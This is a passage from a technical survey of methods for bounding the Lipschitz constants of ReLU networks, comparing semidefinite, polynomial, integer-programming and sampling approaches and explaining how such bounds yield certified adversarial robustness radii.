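In a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the vector d equals W₀Δ, and the output changes by W₁e. If ‖W₁e‖² ≤ ρ‖Δ‖² for all changes that the network can produce, √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. To prove this for a given ρ, it is enough to find non-negative numbers λᵢ, called multipliers, such that

‖W₁e‖² − ρ‖Δ‖² + 2Σλᵢeᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δ and e whatsoever. The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so for those changes the first two terms together cannot be positive.

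The left-hand side is a quadratic form in Δ and e. It is at most zero for all Δ and e if and only if the matrix with rows (−ρI, W₀ᵀT) and (TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T) has no positive eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. Minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find in polynomial time. A deeper network gives a larger matrix, with one row of blocks for the input and one for each hidden layer.

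LipSDP is exact for |x|. If the input changes by t, then d₁ = t and d₂ = −t, and the output changes by e₁ + e₂. With both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, the left-hand side simplifies to −(e₁ − e₂ − t)², which is never positive. The bound is therefore √ρ = 1.

In the network for x, the output changes by e₁ − e₂. The values t = 1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1 satisfy both slope constraints with equality, so the multipliers drop out and the left-hand side equals 4 − ρ. Therefore ρ must be at least 4, and LipSDP returns 2. These values describe both units being on, which never happens in this network, but LipSDP cannot exclude them because each of its constraints concerns a single unit.

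No method that uses only the weights can give a valid Lipschitz bound below 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x. The network ReLU(x + 0.01) − ReLU(−x) has the same weight matrices, and its slope is 2 between −0.01 and 0, where both units are on. The product bound, SeqLip and LipSDP all ignore the biases, so each gives the same bound for both networks.

### The cost and accuracy of LipSDP

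Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for every pair of units, and they presented it as the most accurate.

But the pairwise constraint is false in general. It applies the slope condition to the difference between two units:

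(e₁ − e₂)((d₁ − d₂) − (e₁ − e₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose both inputs rise by 1 while one unit is on and the other is off. Then e₁ − e₂ = 1 and d₁ − d₂ = 0, so the left-hand side is −1. Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses only the other two versions as benchmarks.

Doubling the units in a single hidden layer from 1,500 to 3,000 increased LipSDP-Neuron's running time about ninefold, from 82 seconds to 735. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in about 12 minutes, by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Each cut loosens the bound, as the product bound does between every pair of adjacent layers. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest writing convolutions as dense layers, but a layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid has about 200,000 units, far more than the 3,000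 in the single-layer test.

On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues also report that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds almost coincide with the true constants. They base this on the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. That product is the network's Jacobian only where every unit is on, and a ReLU network may have no such input. For the network that computes x, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. The close agreement therefore shows that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds are near the best possible for a method that ignores biases, but even the best such bound may be far above the true constant.

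### Splitting the program by layer

Most entries in the LipSDP matrix are zero, because each layer's block overlaps only with those of the neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, though a solver must still choose all the multipliers together.

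Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, chooses them one layer at a time. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i and Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer i, in a slightly different scaling. Starting from M₀ = I, ECLipsE computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

for each hidden layer in turn. This is block elimination, the matrix version of solving a system of equations one variable at a time. If every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Wₗ Mₗ₋₁⁻¹ Wₗᵀ, where l is the last layer, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

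For fixed multipliers, this calculation gives exactly the same bound as the large matrix. ECLipsE picks each multiplier Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that takes the next weight matrix into account. It cannot revise the multipliers of earlier layers, so it can lose some accuracy.

A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, avoids solving semidefinite programs. It gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ. This multiplier does not depend on the next layer's weights, so the bound takes only partial advantage of the mismatch between layers. For |x|, ECLipsE-Fast returns √2, the geometric mean of the exact constant, 1, and the product bound, 2.

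For n hidden layers of m units, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. They compared the methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs and 80 units per layer, and stopped any run after 15 minutes. The table shows each bound as a fraction of the product bound, along with the computing time.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
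|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | no result | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | no result | 0.670 (82 s) | no result | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | no result | 0.557 (157 s) | no result | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer loses almost no accuracy in these tests. However, the gain over the product bound is less than a factor of two even for 100 layers, and it shrinks as the layers get wider. With 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 0.38 of the product bound at 20 units per layer and 0.72 at 100. At the same depth, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300 units, while ECLipsE-Fast took about 16 seconds at a width of 1,000.

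The same tests included CPLip, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet whose running time grows exponentially with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani describe it as the most accurate method on small networks, whereas Fazlyab and colleagues had found it looser than LipSDP-Neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani's CPLip values are almost exactly half their LipSDP-Layer values for every network that both methods could handle. This constant ratio looks more like a difference in how the values are scaled than a tighter bound.

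*ECLipsE* bounds global Lipschitz constants. Its successor, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2026), bounds the constant on a chosen region and allows a separate range of slopes for each unit. A ReLU's slope is always 1 if its input stays positive throughout the region, and always 0 if its input stays negative. In the network for x, any interval that excludes zero fixes both slopes, which is enough to lower the bound from 2 to the exact value of 1. Biases affect the local bound because they help determine which units are on in a region.

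*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proves that narrower slope ranges never make the optimal bound worse. Computation time still grows linearly with depth, and a closed-form version again avoids semidefinite programs. On small enough regions, the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian that automatic differentiation gives at a single point.

Even with these decompositions, methods based on LipSDP are much less scalable than the product bound, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

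### Polynomial programs and sharper constraints

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduces a different method, LiPopt. When the slopes are free, as in SeqLip, the rate at which a single output changes in a given direction is a polynomial in the slopes and the direction's coordinates. LiPopt bounds the maximum of this polynomial using a sequence of linear programs. Programs of higher degree give tighter bounds but are larger, and LiPopt reduces their size by leaving out combinations of units that share no connections.

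Memory is the main limit on LiPopt. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) compares it with a method that uses semidefinite programs instead. On random networks with two layers of 80 units, the semidefinite method was faster than LiPopt at degree 3 and gave much tighter bounds. At degree 4, LiPopt gave the tighter bounds, but it was slower and ran out of memory on the more densely connected networks. On a trained network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, LiPopt ran out of memory even at degree 3.

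In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) kept the semidefinite program but described ReLU more precisely, using copositive multipliers, which can use the fact that activations are never negative. Suppose one of the two inputs being compared in the network for x is 0. Both activations are zero there, so e₁ and e₂ are the activations at the other input, and e₁e₂ ≥ 0. Adding 4e₁e₂ to the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition, with both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, turns it into −(e₁ − e₂ − t)², which is never positive. The bound for changes measured from 0 is therefore 1 instead of 2.

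Ebihara and colleagues also derive a test that can confirm a computed bound is exact. Their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input of interest.

### Exact computation by integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis compute local Lipschitz constants exactly with a method called LipMIP, which uses a binary variable to represent whether each hidden unit is on or off. One set of constraints ties each variable to the sign of the unit's input, so the only combinations allowed are those that some network input in the region produces. Another set encodes the chain rule, which computes the gradient by multiplying by these variables.

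Products are normally out of reach for linear constraints, but a product with an on-off variable is an exception. If z lies between known limits l and u, then w = za follows from the linear inequalities

la ≤ w ≤ ua and z − u(1 − a) ≤ w ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force w to equal 0 when a = 0 and z when a = 1. A mixed-integer solver can then search for the gradient with the largest norm. The worst-case time is exponential, but a solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a much faster linear program, LipLP, whose result is also an upper bound.

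LipMIP works for the ℓ∞ distance (the largest change in any coordinate) and the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), because the corresponding gradient norms can be expressed with linear constraints. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) instead uses quadratic programs with integer variables. These programs give upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and the paper states conditions under which both bounds equal it.

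LipMIP also requires the network's kinks to be in general position. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x, violates this condition because both units switch at x = 0. The program lets a unit with input exactly zero count as either on or off, so it could count both as on at that point and would return 2. If the network were changed to ReLU(x − 0.01) − ReLU(−x), the kinks would be separate and LipMIP would return the correct value of 1.

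### Sampled gradients and CLEVER

The largest gradient norm over a random sample of inputs is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is quick to compute even for large networks, but it cannot certify robustness because the gradient norm may be larger at inputs outside the sample.

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a network's local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm in a ball around a data point. Because sampling can miss this maximum, CLEVER draws many batches of inputs from the ball and records the largest gradient norm in each. It then fits these batch maxima with a distribution from extreme value theory that has a finite upper limit, and uses that limit as its estimate. The estimate may be too high or too low.

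*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) gives a counterexample in which a network first rounds its input to a grid of fixed values. The rounded input is constant almost everywhere, so nearly every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero, as if the network were flat. But a tiny change can move the input to the next grid value and change the output a lot. Strictly, such a network has no Lipschitz constant, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp gives it one. If the ramps cover a millionth of a one-dimensional interval, 1,000 random samples have about a 0.1% chance of hitting any of them.

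### Comparison with the exact constant

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods on two groups of small networks. Networks in the first group had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and were trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. For these, Jordan and Dimakis computed the constants over small balls in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Networks in the second group had ten inputs and were trained on synthetic data, and their constants were computed over the whole unit cube. The table gives the average error relative to the exact constant. FastLip propagates upper and lower bounds through the network and its gradient.

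| Method | Digits, small balls | Synthetic data, whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | +213% | +997% |

LipLP and FastLip did better than LipSDP on the small balls, where many units cannot change state, and much worse on the whole cube. The comparison also puts LipSDP at a disadvantage, because it bounds a global constant in Euclidean distance, while the exact values are local and use the largest-coordinate distance. CLEVER's estimates were too high in one group and too low in the other, so they cannot serve as upper or lower bounds.

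The exact calculation took 69 seconds on average for the digit networks, with a standard deviation of 70. Sixty hidden units have about 10¹⁸ on-off patterns, so the solver ruled out nearly all of them without checking them individually. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. The product bound, which was the loosest in both groups, took less than a millisecond.

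The last table lists what each method's result guarantees, how much computation the method needs, and the largest network it handled in the tests above. Here n is the number of hidden layers and m is the number of units in each.

| Method | Result | Cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | upper bound | one spectral norm per layer | AlexNet |
| SeqLip, all patterns | upper bound | doubles with each unit added to a layer | 10 layers of 20 units |
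| Greedy SeqLip | estimate | gradient ascent for each activation layer | AlexNet, using 200 singular values per layer |
| LipSDP-Neuron | upper bound | order of n⁴m⁴ | one hidden layer of 3,000 units; 50,000 units in five-layer pieces |
| ECLipsE | upper bound | order of nm⁴ | 100 layers of 160 units |
| ECLipsE-Fast | upper bound | order of nm³ | 50 layers of 1,000 units |
| LiPopt | upper bound | grows steeply with degree and number of connections | two layers of 80 units |
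| LipMIP | exact, local | exponential in the worst case | 784 inputs, 60 hidden units |
| Sampled gradients | lower bound | one gradient per sample | 784 inputs, 60 hidden units; applicable to any size |
| CLEVER | estimate | one gradient per sample, plus a fit | 784 inputs, 60 hidden units; applicable to any size |

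## How loose the estimates are on trained networks

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants only for networks with about 60 hidden units. For much larger networks, researchers can only find lower and upper bounds. The largest gradient norm at a sample of inputs gives a lower bound, and the product bound gives an upper one. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower is the largest factor by which either can be wrong.

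Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks, from small fully connected ones to large image classifiers. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples. Comparing outputs for pairs of examples also gives a lower bound, but it requires a calculation for every pair and gave worse estimates.

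They also define an effective Lipschitz constant, the local constant on the region the data come from and its neighbourhood. It lies between the lower bound and the global constant.

### Which bound the constant follows

In one test, Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network to sort points in a square into three classes. The largest gradient norm at the training points was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. Because the network has only two inputs, it is feasible to sample the whole square densely, and the largest gradient norm over a million points was 144.2. The maximum at the training points was within 6% of this value, while the product bound was 2.7 times as large.

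The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes. The classes overlapped by design, so some training points lay close to those boundaries. Khromov and Singh expect the same on real data, because adversarial examples show that ordinary images also lie near a decision boundary.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet (about 1.2 million labelled photographs), the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. For a vision transformer, only lower bounds were available, because standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

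Even the lower bound takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing all 1.2 million would take almost as much computation as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images for ResNet50 and 50,000 for the transformer.

To check whether the network was much steeper at points away from the training examples, the researchers took the 1,000 ImageNet examples with the largest Jacobian norms in a smaller network, ResNet18, and computed the norm at a million weighted averages of these images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raised the lower bound only marginally. Inputs from outside the training distribution had a similarly small effect in a test on simpler data.

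Khromov and Singh conclude that the effective constant follows the lower bound much more closely than the upper one. The evidence is good for typical inputs near the data, but every check relied on a sample, and on Jordan and Dimakis's small digit networks, sampled gradients gave values well below the exact constants. The global constant of ResNet50 also remains unknown, because it depends on inputs far from any photograph as well.

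### Training time, depth, width and label noise

Both bounds rise during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of digits turned into one-dimensional signals. With hidden layers of 256 units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold. The ratio of the product bound to the lower bound therefore hardly changed in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one.

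Part of the growth comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit. But the bounds also grew when the networks minimised squared error, which can reach zero at finite margins. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models training as a random process in continuous time and derives that the product bound grows without limit near convergence.

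Depth mainly affects the product bound, which grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Scaman and Virmaux found in tests on networks with two inputs.

Width has a less regular effect. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The lower bound, the product bound and the average Jacobian norm all rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent. A very wide network can apparently fit the same examples with a smoother function, even though nothing in its training penalises steepness.

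The argument linking the two curves uses the variance between training runs. If every random initialisation leads to a function with Lipschitz constant at most C, the variance of the prediction at an input x is at most 6C²‖x‖² plus a term that does not depend on x. The measured variance followed the shape of this bound, but an upper bound cannot show that a smaller constant caused the lower variance.

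Khromov and Singh trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. As the noise increased, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant first rose and then fell. A network that memorises contradictory labels on similar images needs steep slopes between them. Once the noise exceeds what the network can memorise, its output flattens. If labels are +1 or −1 at random, for example, the best prediction under squared error is 0 everywhere, which has Lipschitz constant 0. The turning point came at larger widths when there was more noise, and the widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

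### Networks with random weights

Random networks are simple enough for mathematicians to find the order of magnitude of the true constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N units. The hidden weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/N, close to a common way of initialising a network, and the output weights have variance 1. If all biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of

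√(d · ln(eL)),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm.

The constant barely depends on depth. Going from 10 to 20 hidden layers raises this expression by about 10%. The same change multiplies the product bound by about 2.83¹⁰, or 33,000, because a wide random matrix with this variance has spectral norm close to 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Such a matrix stretches few vectors by nearly that much. On average, such a layer leaves a vector's squared length unchanged after ReLU sets the negative coordinates to zero.

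Earlier upper bounds were looser. One by some of the same researchers, which also covers networks with biases, contains a factor Cᴸ when there is more than one hidden layer. Another, for very wide networks without biases, avoids exponential growth with depth but is of order √(d · ln N), so it grows with width. Dirksen and colleagues improve on both in the wide zero-bias case by bounding how much the gradient can differ between nearby inputs. Most of their lower bound comes from a single fixed input, where the gradient's length is already of order √d. The network is therefore only about √ln(eL) times as steep at its steepest point as at an arbitrary input, which is a factor of 1.8 for ten hidden layers, ignoring the unspecified constants.

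Adding biases to a ReLU network can raise its Lipschitz constant but never lower it, because far from the origin the biases become negligible and the network has almost the same slopes as it would without them. For common bias distributions, such as a normal distribution with mean zero, the upper bound on the constant grows as √d · (√L + √ln N). It is not known whether the true constant grows that fast.

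These theorems describe networks before training. They support Khromov and Singh's reading of ResNet50 in one respect, since they show that a product bound can be exponentially too large while the gradient at a single input is nearly right. But training changes the lower bound on the constant by a factor of at least 40, even at 65,536 units. It also makes the weight matrices depend on one another, so the directions they stretch most may line up more often than they would by chance. This would fit the fourfold fall in the ratio between the bounds at that width.

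The result also requires very wide layers, with the width N at least of order d · L⁶ · ln(eL). For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion units per layer if the unspecified factor is 1. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work.

### Three sources of looseness

A product bound can exceed the change a typical perturbation causes because it multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, covers every possible input, and assumes the worst direction. Only the multiplication can make the bound overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant.

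A better algorithm can reduce that error, and an exact method removes it. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show that the error appears as soon as an activation layer with biases sits between two weight matrices. Let d hidden units each compute ReLU(x + bᵢ), and let the output add them with alternating signs. The product bound is d for any biases. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half of the units switch on before the others and the constant is d/2. Every method that ignores biases, including LipSDP, gives the same bound in both cases, so it must return at least d/2 even when the biases are equal and the output never changes.

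Part of the error depends only on which set of weights represents the function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the product bound far larger. An algorithm can also choose the scaling factors to lower the bound.

Kuang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. The original product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling gave just over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

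The global Lipschitz constant is set by the worst input in the whole input space, so only a local constant can exclude steep regions far from the data. For random networks with zero biases, covering the whole input space loosens the estimate only a little, but no comparable result exists for trained networks. Nobody knows how much of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 comes from multiplying the layers' constants and how much comes from steep regions far from the data.

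Even at a single input, the spectral norm of the Jacobian measures the effect of a small step in the worst direction. For one output with d inputs, a small step in a random direction has a root-mean-square effect √d times smaller than a step of the same length along the gradient. For the ImageNet classifiers above, which have 150,528 inputs, that factor is about 388. A Lipschitz constant therefore greatly overstates the effect of random noise on a single score, but not the effect of an attacker who knows the gradient, and a robustness guarantee has to cover such attacks.

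### Training the network to suit the bound

Kuang and colleagues train the network so that the product bound becomes a good estimate, rather than improving the estimate for a finished network. A simple example has two layers and no activation functions. The first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 10 × 10 = 100. Training can lower the bound to 1 without changing the function.

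Kuang and colleagues prove that, for linear layers whose product is the identity, the bound is smallest exactly when it is correct. They expect something similar in nonlinear networks with many spare parameters, but call their theory semi-rigorous.

Their training procedure minimises

loss + μ · (product bound),

where μ is the weight of the penalty. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies μ by the ratio of the current product bound to the desired limit. The penalty therefore becomes heavier while the bound exceeds the limit and lighter when it is below.

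They also replace ReLU with a pair of functions, so that each hidden unit with input v outputs both cos v and sin v. The squares of their derivatives, −sin v and cos v, always add up to 1, so this activation layer preserves the length of every small change, whereas ReLU can erase the change. The pair also makes separate hidden biases unnecessary, because a shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine. For example, sin x + sin(x + π) is always zero. Computing it with two separate sine units gives a product bound of 2, but in the new form both output weights are 0, so the bound is 0.

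On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues trained networks with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and nine outputs, using ten limits on the Lipschitz constant between 10 and 100. Nine outputs are enough for ten digits because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The table gives the training loss at four of the limits. The last column gives the best result among four architectures that keep the constant below the limit by construction.

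| Limit on the constant | Penalty, ReLU | Penalty, cosine and sine | Best built-in constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The cosine and sine networks had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, all above 17. The practical difference was small, since every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit. These losses show that a network can fit the digits under a product bound of 10, but not how close that bound is to the true constant.

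Kuang and colleagues measured how close the product bound was to the true Lipschitz constant for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The limit was 1, and the hidden layers had between 8 and 128 units. For the cosine and sine networks, a search over pairs of inputs gave lower bounds on the true constant between 0.52 and 0.76, while the product bounds were between 0.97 and 0.99. The product bound was therefore at most 1.3 to 1.9 times the true constant, depending on the width. For ReLU networks trained with the same penalty, the corresponding range was 1.9 to 4.0. The true gaps may be smaller, because the search may have missed the pair whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs.

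At every width, the cosine and sine autoencoders also had a reconstruction error 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. However, each network learned its own distance measure during training, and the limit of 1 on its Lipschitz constant holds only for that measure. The constant could be much larger in Euclidean distance, because training did not limit how much the learned distance could differ from the Euclidean one.

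## From a Lipschitz constant to a robustness certificate

A classifier's prediction changes only when another class's score overtakes the highest one. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so it gives a distance around the input within which the prediction cannot change.

Let the score vector F have Lipschitz constant L, and let i be the predicted class and j a rival. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. A movement of that length closes the gap between the two scores fastest if it lowers Fᵢ and raises Fⱼ by L‖δ‖/√2 each. The difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ therefore has a constant of at most √2 L, and

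Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fⱼ(x + δ) ≥ Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) − √2 L‖δ‖.

The prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius

margin / (√2 · L),

as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove. When the correct class is unknown, a program uses the lead of the highest score over the second-highest, which equals the margin whenever the prediction is right.

A margin of 2 with L = 10 certifies a radius of 0.141. This is just above 36/255, a standard test radius for CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of length 36/255 could alter one of the image's 3,072 values by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each. If the best available estimate of L for the same network is a product bound of 1,000, the certified radius falls to 0.0014. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't cover any altered version of a stored image, because the smallest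 possible change, one level in one value, has length 0.0039.

A large margin is not evidence of robustness without a Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

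### Bounding each score difference

The formula with √2 L allows for two scores that move in opposite directions. If they tend to move together, a direct bound on their difference gives a larger radius. Let wᵢ be the row of last-layer weights for class i, and let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before it. The difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ then has a constant of at most K‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

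(Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / (K · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

For example, suppose K = 1 and the last layer has two rows, (3, 1) and (3, −1), one for each class. Its spectral norm is √18, so the general formula divides the margin by √2 · √18 = 6. The rows differ by (0, 2), which has norm 2, so the sharper formula divides the margin by 2 and certifies a radius three times as large.

Researchers compare networks by fixing a radius and reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. This is a lower bound on the share that the network classifies correctly and that are robust to every perturbation within the fixed radius. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, because an attack can miss a perturbation that changes the prediction.

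### Local certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, based their certificates on local Lipschitz constants. They argued that a global constant is a poor fit for an ideal robust classifier, because such a classifier is nearly constant over large regions and steep only between them.

Their method chooses a ball of radius R around the input and finds an upper bound K on the gradient norm of Fᵢ − Fⱼ inside it. The certified radius against class j is the smaller of R and (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))/K. It cannot exceed R because K bounds the gradient only inside the ball. A larger ball raises this limit but may also raise K. Suppose the scores differ by 2, and K is 5 for R = 0.3 and 8 for R = 0.5. The larger ball certifies a radius of 2/8 = 0.25, while the smaller one certifies 0.3, since 2/5 = 0.4 exceeds R. A binary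 search finds the best R.

The theorem covers smooth networks of any depth, but Hein and Andriushchenko derived a computable K only for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the calculation must treat almost every path from input to output separately. On networks with 1,024 hidden units, the radius certified with the global constant was on average between 13% and 69% of the radius certified with the local constant, depending on the data and the form of regularisation. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

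### Training through the bound

Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that global Lipschitz constants can give useful certificates if the network is trained for them. In Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a target radius c. For each training example, the method adds √2 cL to every score except that of the correct class, then computes the usual loss. The correct class still has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds √2 cL, which is the condition for a certified radius of c. Because L depends on the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or lowering L. Estimating L at each step takes about as much computation as adding one example to the batch.

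On a small network for 28 × 28 images, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is slightly more than 0.97, the median perturbation an attack needed to fool the ordinary network. Most of the improvement came from a tighter product bound, which was about 40 times the estimated global Lipschitz constant in the ordinary network and 1.4 times in the new one. Both ratios may be too high, because the constants were estimated from sampled gradients.

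The certificates were much weaker for a 16-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy against an attack of length 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%, while its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, but its median certified radius was only about 0.03. A very large c does not help, because the loss then favours a constant function, which is perfectly robust but gives every input the same output.

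Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have an extra class meaning "not certified", with score

max over j ≠ i of (Fⱼ(x) + ε · Kᵢⱼ),

where ε is the required radius and Kᵢⱼ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of Fᵢ − Fⱼ. The predicted class i can beat this score only if no rival can catch up within distance ε. During training, "not certified" is never the right answer, so the ordinary loss penalises both wrong predictions and uncertified ones. Lipschitz-margin training raises every wrong score, whereas a GloRo network adds one score set by the most threatening rival, so classes that are already far behind cause no extra penalty.

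Leino and colleagues also prove that a global constant can certify at least as many points as local constants. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their certified balls would share an input, which cannot have both predictions. For two classes, a new function can place its boundary halfway between neighbouring points of opposite classes and score each input by its signed distance to that boundary. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, and its absolute value exceeds ε at every point in the set, so the global constant certifies them all.

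The theorem does not show that training will find such a function or that its product bound will be tight. On CIFAR-10, a GloRo network had a product bound of 15.8, while a search found a lower bound of 11.0 on the true constant. Using 11.0 instead would have raised the certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. The same search found that the average local constant was at least 3.7, so local bounds might raise certified accuracy further.

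The program that computes a certificate can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original GloRo code while writing a formally verified version. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than the code had left uncertified. Power iteration poses a related risk because it can underestimate L, which makes the certified radius too large.

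### Bound propagation

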